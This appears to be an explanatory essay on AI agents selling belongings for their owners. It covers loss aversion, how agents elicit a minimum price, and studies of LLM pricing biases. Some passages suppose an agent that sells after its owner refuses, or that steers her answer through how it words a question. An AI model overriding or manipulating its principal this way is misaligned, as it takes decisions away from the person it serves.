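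Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them in an office marketplace. Participants couldn't approve or stop individual deals, an arrangement that Anthropic doesn't recommend for real use. In the one run whose deals took effect, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

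Anthropic asked participants about satisfaction and fairness but didn't measure regret. It ran the market four times, and in two of the runs some people had a weaker model, which sold the same items for less on average. Participants saw the results of all four runs before they answered the survey, but didn't know which model had represented them. They rated deals by the weaker and stronger models as equally fair, so people may not feel much regret over a worse price if they don't notice it. In the ticket experiment, by contrast, everyone learned from the coin toss whether the ticket they had given up was the winner.

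This doesn't show that AI agents spare owners the pain of parting with things. The participants were volunteers offering belongings they were willing to sell, and the median price was only $12. Many probably expected to part with their things and felt little reluctance to begin with. Someone whose agent sold a bicycle she used every week might feel differently.

### What the agent takes from its instructions

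If delegation doesn't make the owner more willing to sell, her agent may bargain for the price she would have demanded herself. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), studied how much an AI agent's behavior reflects the person it acts for. They had people write prompts, the instructions given to a language model, for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal had $4,000 of surplus to divide. Each person wrote one prompt for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's, and could test both in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonuses grew with the surplus their agents won.

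The agents' results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly, even though everyone had the same goal and the same figures. According to Bronevetsky's notes (2026) on a talk by Imas, differences between the people who wrote the prompts accounted for 73% of the variation. Measured traits, such as demographics and negotiating experience, accounted for about 17%, and differences between the prompts for 63%. These shares overlap because people's traits affect what they write.

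The agents didn't know their principals' gender or personality, but both helped predict the outcomes, and the gender gap was the reverse of the one between human negotiators. People also differed in what Imas and colleagues call machine fluency, the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's own goals. An agent could therefore do badly for a principal who knew exactly what she wanted but explained it badly.

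*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes the study as showing that delegated outcomes "inherit and amplify" differences between principals. Imas and colleagues say more cautiously that the agentic economy "may even amplify" them. Delegation can also change these differences, as the reversed gender gap shows, so people who bargain hard in person won't necessarily have agents that do.

Their experiment doesn't test whether the endowment effect also passes into agents. Nobody owned the car, and every participant wrote prompts for both buyer and seller. The experimenters also supplied the outside options, so a seller didn't have to decide how much she would mind losing the Camry. Bronevetsky's notes list strict price limits as an example of a bad prompt. If participants took that advice, they left out the most direct way for an owner's reluctance to reach her agent. The bicycle's owner states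 a strict limit, so her reluctance should pass to her agent more easily than a personality trait she never mentions, but the Camry experiment can't confirm this inference.

Project Deal provides some evidence from people who did own what they were selling. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When Anthropic controlled for asking prices, almost all of the difference disappeared, and aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. The price an owner named seems to have mattered more than the bargaining style she requested, though some sellers may have named higher prices because they had better things to sell.

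This is compatible with the Camry experiment, where people wrote whole strategies and the main figures were the same for everyone. In Project Deal, sellers set their own prices, and an instruction to be aggressive was only part of what the agent knew. Both studies suggest that differences between principals can remain when agents do the trading, although which instructions convey those differences may vary by market.

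An asking price gives an agent a starting point but not necessarily a minimum. One Project Deal participant's agent sold her broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when running on the stronger model and for $38 when running on the weaker one. A firm minimum of $60 would have prevented only the $38 sale. A minimum of $90 would have prevented both, whether she set it because she loved the bicycle or because she had misjudged its price.

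## Can an agent learn the price by asking?

The agent can ask the owner whether she loves the bicycle or has misjudged its price, but it needs a reason to trust her answer more than the three she has already given. She knows more about this than anyone else, and a language model can talk to her for as long as she likes. But she answered three questions about the same bicycle with $90, $60 and $40, and she will give another answer to a fourth.

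### Four ways to ask for a price

The simplest way to learn the price is to ask an open question, such as "What is the least you would take?" A mandate form with a box for the minimum price is equivalent. The owner has to come up with a number herself, and nothing encourages her to be exact. She may give the price she hopes for instead of the lowest price she would accept.

With a price list, she doesn't have to come up with a number herself. The agent shows her a column of amounts, say from $30 to $120 in steps of $10, and she marks whether she would sell or keep the bicycle at each. If she keeps it at $80 and sells it at $90, her minimum is somewhere between the two. Kahneman and colleagues had their choosers fill in a list of this kind. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006) discuss the drawbacks in *Elicitation Using Multiple Price List Formats*. Some people switch back and forth between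 the two answers, and people may drift towards the middle of the list whatever the item is worth to them. Her answer could therefore drift towards $75 on this list, but towards $130 on a list from $60 to $200.

Unlike either of these methods, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964, rewards an honest answer. It is the random draw used in the mug experiments. The owner states her minimum, and then a price is drawn at random. If that price is at or above her minimum, she sells at the drawn price rather than at her minimum. If it is lower, she keeps the bicycle.

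Suppose the least she would really take is $60. If she states $90, a draw below $60 or above $90 has the same result as an honest answer. But a draw of $75 leaves her with the bicycle when she would rather have the money. If she states $40, a draw of $50 makes her sell for less than she would take. Lying can therefore leave her worse off but never better off, whatever the odds of each price.

The penalty for a small lie is tiny, however. If every price from zero to *M* dollars is equally likely, stating *s* when the true minimum is *r* costs her on average

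(*s* − *r*)² / 2*M*

With *M* = 150, overstating by $30 costs $3 and overstating by $10 costs 33 cents, so an owner who finds it hard to work out her exact minimum has little reason to try. Many people also misunderstand the procedure. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) gave people a card worth exactly $2 and let them sell it this way. Fewer than one in five named a price at or near $2 on their first attempt.

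Honest answers also don't close the gap between selling and buying prices, since mug owners' and buyers' prices stayed far apart under this procedure. At best, the agent learns what price the person would accept as an owner.

An agent can't make a real buyer's offer random, but it can make honesty safe in the same way, by using the owner's answer to decide whether she sells and not how much she gets. She has a good reason to exaggerate her minimum if the agent opens higher for owners with higher minimums, but she gains nothing by inflating it if the agent bargains equally hard regardless. The agent could therefore ask her for two numbers, the price to advertise and the price at which to walk away, and promise that the walk-away price won't affect how it bargains.

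The last method is to present the sale as a choice, such as "Would you rather have the bicycle or $70?" *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) uses the standard terms "value query" for a question that requires a number and "comparison query" for one that requires only a choice of the better of two outcomes. One comparison is enough to decide on one offer. Four comparisons, each halving the remaining range, would locate a minimum between $40 and $90 to within about $3.

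The wording asks the owner to answer as a chooser, but the choosers in the mug experiments had no mug, and she still has a bicycle in the garage. Her answer may be below $90, but nobody can predict whether it will be as low as $60. If it is, the agent will have got a price it can act on by rewording a question, and she may reasonably ask why it picked that wording.

### A first number from nowhere

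In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested how much a meaningless number can change what people will pay. They showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they named the most they would pay for each, with a random device to reward honest answers.

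Students whose digits were in the top half offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for the 20% with the lowest.

Within each student's answers, though, the products were in a sensible order. Almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The digits had shifted all of a student's offers up or down together. An agent that checks its principal's answers against each other could miss this kind of shift. An owner might ask $90 for her bicycle, $45 for her roof rack and $20 for her lock, or an earlier question might lead her to ask $60, $30 and $13, and her values would seem equally settled in both cases.

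Another of their experiments is closer to selling. Students heard an unpleasant noise through headphones and said whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents or, in a second group, for 50 cents. They then named the least they would accept to hear it for various lengths of time. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for about 40. All of them had just heard the noise, so they knew what they were pricing. They also asked for more the longer the noise lasted, so here too the answers were consistent with each other.

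Later experiments suggest that such a strong effect is unusual. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found much weaker effects. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the Effect of Anchoring on Valuations When the Anchor Is Transparently Uninformative*, asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a price that was plainly random, and then asked for the least they would take. In a large sample, the random price had no detectable effect on the second answer.

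That is reassuring about numbers the owner can see are random, but she will rarely meet one. If a mandate form shows "e.g. $120" in grey type, she may suppose somebody chose $120 because bicycles like hers sell for about that much. The example can therefore mislead her even if people are good at ignoring numbers they know are random. An open question avoids this problem because it contains no number, but a price list can't avoid it.

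### The order of the reasons

A question can also change her price by changing what she thinks of first. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, proposed an explanation of the endowment effect called query theory. In this theory, people decide what a thing is worth by asking themselves questions in sequence, such as "Why would I keep it?" and "Why would I rather have the money?" Answers to the first question come easily and make answers to the later one harder to remember, so the first question influences the price more.

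On this theory, an owner first thinks of reasons to keep the thing, while a chooser first thinks of reasons to take the money. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan had sellers and choosers of a mug write down their thoughts as they decided. As predicted, sellers thought of more reasons in favour of the mug than choosers did, and thought of them earlier. These lists predicted the prices people named.

This correlation might arise because people who already want to keep the mug find reasons to keep it, so the researchers also controlled the order in which people listed their reasons. Some sellers and choosers used the order natural to their role, and the usual price gap appeared. Others had to use the reverse order, with sellers starting with reasons to take the money and choosers with reasons to take the mug, and the gap largely disappeared. In a further experiment nobody owned anything, and changing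 the order alone produced a price difference like the one between owners and choosers.

If this is right, much of the bicycle owner's extra $30 comes from which reasons she thinks of first, and an agent could remove that part by asking what she would do with the money before asking for a price. It could also raise her price by first asking what she likes about the bicycle, which is a natural way to open a friendly interview and useful for writing an advertisement. Someone who has ridden a bicycle for six years has many more reasons to recall than someone who has owned a mug for a few minutes, and we can't tell from the mug experiments whether that makes the order matter more or less.

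No order seems neutral, since one of the two questions has to come first. Tossing a coin to choose the order would stop the agent from steering her, but her price would then depend on the coin. The agent could instead go through the reasons in one order, ask for a price, and repeat this a day later in the other order. If she says $85 and then $80, her price is fairly firm, but if she says $90 and then $60, she doesn't have a firm one.

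The asker's leanings can matter as much as the order. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent that was randomly assigned an option to favor, and 86% of the time they chose that option. Their decisions were about statistics, which they knew well, and the bicycle's owner may know less about used bicycles than they did about statistics.

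### What a short interview finds out

Project Deal, the office marketplace where Claude models traded, relied entirely on interviews conducted beforehand. Each interview took less than ten minutes, and the agents couldn't consult people again afterward, even in a bidding war.

Owners named selling prices and would-be buyers named buying prices, but nobody named both for the same thing, so the results can't show how large the gap between any participant's two prices was, or whether an agent would have done better with a choice price. However, higher asking prices accounted for nearly all of the extra money that aggressive sellers got, so an interview that nudged every owner's stated selling price up or down would probably have moved the sale prices too.

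The sale of the broken folding bicycle shows how loose such figures can be. In one run, the seller's agent opened at $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. The buyer's agent had already announced that it could spend up to $100. That was each participant's entire budget from Anthropic, so it may be unrelated to what the bicycle was worth to this buyer.

Another participant's agent bought him a snowboard of the exact model he already owned. The agent had evidently understood his taste, but it didn't know he had a snowboard, so it couldn't tell how much he would want another. An agent that prices things for owners should ask what they already have almost before anything else.

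Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured more directly how much an agent learns from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to get them books they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs.

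Ten books make 45 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. Five minutes of conversation yielded about five more correct pairs than that. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and it may well be, but it would be a weak basis for selling something the owner can't get back. The task was also easier than the one with the bicycle, because nobody had to name a price and everyone had chosen a book they were happy to give up.

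The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they didn't know enough about the people they represented. The researchers re-ran the trading dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. A better model can get a seller a higher price for her bicycle, but that doesn't help her if she would rather have kept it.

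Interviews may work better when they cover something other than price. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people bargain over the sale of a web domain. After some of the pairs had reached a deal, a language model interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. The model added terms such as the payment date, help with the transfer and public credit for the other party. Only 12 of these pairs had included any terms besides price in their original agreements.

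Participants who got the interview were also more satisfied with their deals (5.64 versus 4.90 on a seven-point scale). Some of that difference may be due to the attention they received, because the other pairs had no similar conversation. The participants were playing roles from written instructions, which they could paste into the chat. The interviewer was mostly retrieving facts that the researchers had supplied, so its success doesn't show that people can report how much their own belongings mean to them.

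The approach still suggests useful questions for a seller. The owner may want to keep the bicycle until her new one arrives, or to sell it to someone who will ride it. Terms like these can make her accept a $70 offer she would otherwise refuse, and she can probably describe the terms she wants more easily than she can name a minimum price. The timing of the questions also matters. Yang and Nyarko describe an older negotiation system that suggested improvements based on preferences people had stated at the start. Users often found the suggestions unattractive because their preferences had shifted during the bargaining.

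### When a question is worth its cost

The owner hired an agent partly to save herself the trouble of selling a bicycle, and every question the agent asks her adds to that trouble. Research on automated negotiation takes this burden into account. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes a 2020 competition in which agents represented a user whose preferences they only partly knew and were penalized for each further question they asked. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* distinguishes asking before the negotiation from asking during it, when the buyer's offers may already have affected the answer.

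Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, give a rule for when to ask:

value of a question = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result without asking

The agent should ask a question only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the bother to the user. A question has no benefit if no answer would change what the agent does, however much it would reveal.

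In their example, an agent trades energy with a neighbour for a user, Alice, and has to decide which of two deals to propose first. One is worth a known amount to her, say 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. The agent could ask whether the uncertain deal is worth more than 0.75. If Alice says no, its average value falls to 0.625. That is still more than 0.6, so the agent would propose it first anyway and had no reason to ask. If the known deal were worth 0.7, a "no" would lead the agent to propose that deal first, so the question would have some value.

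Baarslag and Kaisers tested the rule in three simulated negotiations against agents that asked whatever would most reduce their uncertainty about the user. Their agent did better at every penalty for asking. It also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing, as long as the penalty for each question was less than about 6% of the best attainable result. By the same reasoning, if the only offer for the bicycle is $70, the agent needs to know only whether the owner's minimum is above or below $70, not whether it is $86 or $90.

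Let *q* be the chance that $90 is a lasting preference, one she would still hold after thinking it over and learning the relevant facts. Otherwise, suppose the bicycle is worth $60 to her. Selling at $70 then loses her $20 with chance *q* and gains her $10 with chance 1 − *q*, so on average it brings

10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*

dollars. Refusing brings nothing. An agent that was free to use its judgement and couldn't ask would therefore sell only if *q* was below 1/3. It has to be twice as likely that the $90 will fade as that it will last, because a mistaken sale costs twice as much as a missed one.

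Suppose the agent could settle the matter by asking the owner a question. If *q* is below 1/3, the agent would otherwise sell, so asking saves her $20 in the cases where selling would have been wrong. If *q* is above 1/3, it would otherwise refuse, so asking earns her $10 in the cases where she should have sold. On average, the question is worth the smaller of 20*q* and 10(1 − *q*) dollars. This value peaks at $6.67, when *q* is 1/3, so the agent shouldn't ask an owner who would pay $7 to avoid the question.

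This assumes that the agent may sell below her stated minimum. If her instructions forbid that, the agent must refuse unless it asks her, and a reliable answer is worth 10(1 − *q*) for every *q*. An obedient agent therefore has more reason to ask, and the most reason when it is almost certain that she is wrong. For example, when the agent is 90% sure that the $90 will fade, asking is worth $9 if it must obey the minimum and $2 if it may sell below it.

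### When the wording decides the answer

All of this assumes that the user's answer is correct. In Baarslag and Kaisers's experiments, the user is an "oracle" who always answers truthfully. *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, by Baarslag and Gerding, similarly assumes that once a user has said what an offer is worth, the agent knows it for certain. The model is for users who are "unwilling or unable to fully specify their preferences", but it gives the agent the user's reservation value from the start, which is the one thing the agent doesn't know when someone is selling a bicycle for cash.

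Suppose instead that her answer is right 80% of the time. An owner with a lasting preference for $90 says no to $70 in four cases out of five, and an owner for whom the bicycle is really worth $60 says yes in four cases out of five. The value of the question falls as follows:

| Chance that $90 lasts | Free to sell, answer always right | Free to sell, answer right 80% of the time | Bound by $90, answer always right | Bound by $90, answer right 80% of the time |
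|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.00 | $0 | $9.00 | $6.80 |
| 33% | $6.67 | $4.00 | $6.67 | $4.00 |
| 60% | $4.00 | $0.80 | $4.00 | $0.80 |
| 90% | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 | $0 |

If being asked a question bothers the owner as much as losing a dollar, and her answer is certain to be right, an agent free to decide for itself should ask whenever *q* is between 5% and 90%. The range shrinks to between about 17% and 58% if her answer is right 80% of the time.

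The top row shows zero because, by this arithmetic, the agent should sell even if the owner says no. Her refusal raises the chance that her $90 is lasting from 10% to about 31%, which is still below 1/3. But no owner would put up with an agent that asked permission to sell her bicycle and sold it after she refused, so an agent that asks has to respect the answer. Doing so here lowers the average gain from $7.00 to $6.80. An agent free to decide for itself would therefore do slightly better not to ask, and most people will see that as a reason not to give it that freedom.

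Framing also causes more errors in one direction than the other. Suppose *q* is 1/3 and a reliable answer would be worth $6.67. If the agent asks "Would you part with it for $70?", every owner with a lasting preference might say no, and so might 70% of the others, because the question makes them think about losing the bicycle. The answer is then worth $2. If the agent asks "Would you rather have the bicycle or $70?", all the owners who value it at $60 might choose the money, along with 40% of those with a lasting preference, who would regret it. That answer is worth $4. These percentages are invented to illustrate that the better wording depends on which mistakes it causes and how much they cost.

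In the extreme case, the wording alone determines the answer. An agent learns nothing from a no if every owner says no to the first question. If every owner says yes to the second, an agent that believes the answer can do harm. When *q* is 1/2, it should refuse $70, but it will ask, hear yes and sell, at an average loss of $5. It will also have the owner's consent on record, which makes the mistake harder to notice than if it had sold without asking.

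Repeating the question in the same words doesn't help much, because the same frame is likely to produce the same error. The agent can ask in both wordings, which helps when the answers agree, but at $70 they are likely to differ, and then the agent still doesn't know the person's price.

The owner may have no settled preference between the bicycle and $70, in which case there is no *q* to estimate and the calculation doesn't apply. The agent would still have reason to ask her, because her answer would count as her decision. It should describe the offer fairly, perhaps giving both wordings side by side, and then do what she says.

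Baarslag and Gerding also suggest how an agent should choose which of several options to ask about, and this suggestion holds up despite these doubts. In their example, two software deals have the same average value to a buyer, but one could be worth anything from 0 to 1 and the other only from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent should ask about the first deal, because the buyer may value it highly and can fall back on something else if she doesn't. Similarly, if one buyer offers the bicycle's owner $70 and another offers a tent that she might value at $20 or $120, the agent should ask her about the tent first.

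The agent can also avoid the problem by asking factual questions: when she last rode the bicycle, whether she would replace it and what she thinks a replacement costs. None of these requires her to weigh a loss against a gain, and the agent can check the replacement cost. She is more likely to have a lasting attachment to a bicycle she rides to work every day than to one that has stood in a shed for two years. She may still take such questions as reasons to keep or sell the bicycle. An owner who has just described her favourite ride will have it in mind when the agent brings up the $70.

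## Can an agent infer the price, and what does the language model add of its own?

An agent that doesn't trust the owner's answers can look at what she does instead. Suppose she has set no minimum price for her bicycle, and the agent knows only that she turned down $70 last week. Nobody worded a question for her, and real money was at stake, so her refusal looks like better evidence than a figure typed into a form.

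But if she expected to keep the bicycle, her refusal shows only that *v* × *k* is more than 70, where *v* is its consumption value and *k* grows with her loss aversion λ. Her refusal, like a stated minimum of $90, could come from an owner who values the bicycle at $60 and has a λ of 2, or from one who values it at $90 and has no loss aversion.

Further offers don't help the agent tell these owners apart. If an owner refuses $85 and accepts $95, the agent learns only that her minimum is about $90, which it would also have learned from the mandate form.

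### Every value fits every refusal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They study inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from her behaviour. They model the person as a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. The learner observes only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

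Even a learner that already knows what a person would do in every situation can't work out the person's reward function from that knowledge, because for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour that the learner saw.

Three of their odd cases can be pictured as bicycle owners. The first cares about nothing and refuses low offers by reflex. The second is fully rational and values refusing low offers for its own sake. The third wants to sell at $70 and keep the bicycle at $95, but always does the opposite of what she wants. All three turn down $70 and accept $95, and an agent could not tell them apart by their responses to any future offer.

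Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't dismiss these silly explanations as scientists usually would, by preferring simpler ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Any such program also has to produce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The silly explanations are hardly longer than that description, so they are among the simplest. A realistic account of human biases is longer. Reversing both its reward function and its planner adds almost nothing to the length, so an account in which the owner wants the opposite of everything is about as simple as the realistic one. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language.

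Nobody will build an agent that assumes the perverse owner, but economists defend two of the other ways to split an owner's behavior into a reward function and a planner. In the first, the pain of parting with the bicycle is part of her reward function and she plans well, so selling at $70 would harm her. In the second, her reward function contains only what the bicycle and the money are worth to her, and her planner gives losses too much weight, so selling at that price would benefit her. Both accounts predict the same behavior in every situation, so an agent could know for certain that her λ is 2 and still not know whether to correct for it.

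Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which no amount of observation can supply. They compare this with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They also note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions and that an agent could adopt them. Adopting them would help with an owner who sells for $60 because she misread an offer of $90. It would help less with loss aversion, because experts disagree about whether it is irrational.

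### Assumptions that make inference possible

The usual assumption is that people choose well apart from random slips. A learner then treats an action as more likely the better it is for the person. For the bicycle, this could mean

probability of selling at *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*p* − *v*)/10)

An owner with a *v* of $60 would then refuse $70 about 27% of the time, and one with a *v* of $90 would refuse it about 88% of the time. Suppose the agent initially assigns the two values equal probability, and the owner then refuses $70 three times. The chance of three refusals is about 2% if *v* is $60 and 68% if it is $90, so the agent's probability that *v* is $90 rises to 97%.

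If the user is loss-averse, the agent will be very confident in the wrong conclusion. Loss aversion pushes the user in the same direction every time, but the formula models each refusal as an independent error. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this weakness in their account of earlier work, where systematic errors mislead a learner that models errors as random.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman developed an early alternative in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They specify particular biases in advance, such as short-sighted planning or a pull towards immediate rewards that makes people abandon their own plans. They then estimate the biases and preferences together by finding which combinations make the observed behaviour likely.

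Suppose the bicycle agent allows for only two kinds of owner, one with a *v* of $60 and a λ of 2, and one with a *v* of $90 and a λ of 1. Both would refuse $70, so the agent can't tell from a refusal which kind she is. Suppose it also knows that she passed up the same model at $65 before she owned a bicycle. The loss-averse kind would have paid at most $40 and the other up to $90, so this points to loss aversion. The evidence is decisive only because the agent assumed away every other explanation, including that she has come to enjoy cycling since.

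In a 2019 paper, Anca Dragan and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of listing them. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the method needed either a planner that is close to rational with random slips, or practice on tasks where the learner already knows what the person wants. The second option is attractive because an agent could study how the owner falls short when her goal is obvious, then apply what it learns to the price of her bicycle.

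People set selling prices differently when the value is obvious. The Cornell students traded tokens of known cash value almost exactly as theory predicts, but then hardly traded their mugs. An agent that had studied them on tokens would have concluded that they weren't loss-averse, and would have accepted their mug prices without adjustment.

### Why one price doesn't convert into another

The bicycle example used a buying decision to interpret a selling decision, which works only if the same *v* and λ underlie both. The best evidence on that is discouraging. In most experiments, some people buy and others sell, but Chapman and colleagues had each person do both, with two lottery tickets. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2015 and most of them again six months later, then 1,000 new people in 2016 and another 1,000 in 2020.

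People's selling prices were either uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated with their buying prices, depending on the analysis. Careless answers don't seem to be the reason, since the result held after several corrections for measurement error. An earlier version of the work, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, reports that each price was fairly stable over time and that the correlation in published experiments with students was about 0.15 to 0.2.

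If everyone had the same *k*, buying prices would be a fixed fraction of selling prices and the correlation would be 1. A fixed conversion factor therefore can't be right for lottery tickets. The model can still produce a weak correlation if *k* varies from person to person. A high *v* raises both prices, whereas a high *k* raises the selling price and lowers the buying price. If the two vary independently, the correlation between the logarithms of the prices is

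(variance of log *v* − variance of log *k*) / (variance of log *v* + variance of log *k*)

This is zero when people differ as much in loss aversion (*k*) as in how much they like the thing (*v*). A high selling price is then as likely to come from strong loss aversion as from strong liking, so an agent should attribute only half of the difference from the typical price, on a logarithmic scale, to liking. Suppose the typical owner of such a bicycle asks $90 and has a *v* of $60, and another owner asks $180. If both owners had the same *k*, her *v* would be $120. A better estimate is 60 × √2, or about $85, though this is only an estimate for the average owner who asks $180.

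Tastes probably differ more for bicycles than for lottery tickets, because some people never cycle, so a person's buying and selling prices may be more closely related for bicycles. Chapman and colleagues chose lotteries because, if loss aversion causes the gap between the two prices, the connection should be easiest to see when the good and the price are both money. They measured loss aversion from gambles in three ways, and each measure was at most weakly related to the size of a person's gap.

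Other studies disagree on this point. Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva found a positive relationship among students, and Simon Gächter and colleagues found one in Germany with a physical object. Dietmar Fehr and Dorothea Kübler found none in a representative German sample. Chapman and colleagues suspect that the type of participant matters, because they saw signs of a relationship in their own data among the 5–10% who scored highest on an intelligence test. These mixed results give an agent little basis for a correction.

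One theory that fits their results, called cautious utility, implies that the agent is looking for a number that doesn't exist. In this theory, a person knows only a range for what a thing is worth to her in dollars. Out of caution, she won't sell for less than the top of the range or pay more than the bottom. The bicycle owner's $90 and $40 would then be the two ends of that range, and an agent that converted $90 into $60 would be more precise about the bicycle's value than she is.

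### Models that sell cheap and buy dear

An agent built on a language model can name a price even when the owner has given it no basis for one. A short chat like those in Anthropic's Project Swap leaves many of her preferences unknown, and the agent may fill the gaps with what the model learned in training about what things are worth.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, ran a version of the mug experiment on language models. They described seven or so ordinary items, including a mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. In one condition, they told the model it had just been given the item, then asked for the lowest price it would accept. In the other, they told it it didn't own the item, then asked for the most it would pay.

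Every model tested (Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) set a lower price when selling than when buying, which is the reverse of what people do. Qwen3 4B's average price was $5.17 when selling and $7.89 when buying.

The model may have asked a low price partly because it took selling to mean clearing out junk, but this can't be the whole explanation. Tak and colleagues tested it by telling the same Qwen3 model either that it wanted to get rid of the item, or that the item was a gift and someone had asked to buy it. Its asking price was $3.84 in the first case and $4.13 in the second, which is a difference in the expected direction, but both prices are far below $7.89. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may also have taught them to name a fair price instead of a self-interested one, though they didn't test this.

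The reversal would matter most to a principal who sets no limit. A loss-averse owner who names her own minimum may miss good sales. An agent that used the Qwen3 figures would make the sale, but it might lose her $2.72 by accepting $5.17 from a buyer who would have paid $7.89, and it might overpay by the same amount when buying for her. The experiment doesn't show that agents do this, because the model was pricing its own imaginary mug and had no principal.

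The reversal may also depend on the test. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models questions about management decisions and scored each bias from −1 to 1. GPT-4o scored only 0.06 for the endowment effect but 0.62 for loss aversion. Loss-aversion scores averaged 0.33 across the models and ranged from about zero for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.73 for WizardLM-2 8x22B. An agent's developer therefore can't assume either that a model prices things as people do or that it has no bias.

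### How good would $70 feel?

An agent might try to imagine how the owner will feel after the sale. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models to rate how winning or losing between 20 pence and £12 would feel, from −50 to 50. The answers describe how a model turns amounts of money into words about feelings, and aren't evidence that the model has feelings.

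When each amount came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models trained as assistants rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at about 50, the top of the scale, and losses of the same amounts at about −26. For amounts up to £2, the averages were about 38 and −10. People who did the same task in an earlier study rated gains and losses about equally. The models also reacted strongly to tiny sums, so a small win scored close to a large one.

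Much of this disappeared when Marks and Vollberg gave GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5 all the amounts in one prompt, so the models could compare them. The ratings became almost proportional to the money. The preference for gains disappeared in GPT-5 Nano and became a slight emphasis on losses in Kimi K2.5.

The models' choices differed again when the options were gambles and sure amounts. Their estimated loss aversion (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. Tak and colleagues similarly found a λ of about 1 for Qwen3. So a model that bases its advice to the bicycle owner on its own choices may recommend a sale she would regret.

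The format of an agent's reasoning could also affect its advice. If it first rates how nice getting $70 would be, then separately rates how bad losing the bicycle would be, the sale may look better than it would in a direct comparison. This extrapolates from experiments that involved only money.

Some of the skew toward gains probably comes from the text that models learn from, since Llama 3.1 405B showed it even in a version without training that rewards cheerful answers. Marks and Vollberg point out that positive words are more common than negative ones in human writing, even though bad events tend to affect people more.

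The researchers describe a dilemma for anyone who builds an agent. If the agent maximises expected money, it ignores how its user experiences losses. If it consults the model's own ratings, it introduces a bias its user doesn't share. If it adopts the user's preferences, it also adopts her inconsistencies. The researchers asked models only about the models' own feelings, so whether a model would be better at predicting a particular person's feelings is still unknown.

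### What models spend on a user's behalf

Researchers in two studies told the model that it was deciding for someone else, which is closer to an agent's job. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models book hotel rooms in Hong Kong. Each model made 240 choices between two rooms that differed in price and in features such as the view, with no information about the user.

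The researchers then worked out what each feature was worth from the choices. If a harbour view makes a model as much more likely to pick a room as a price cut of HK$264 does, its implied willingness to pay for the view is HK$264. They compared the results with those of an earlier study of human guests:

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |
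| Access to the hotel club | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |
| Free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |

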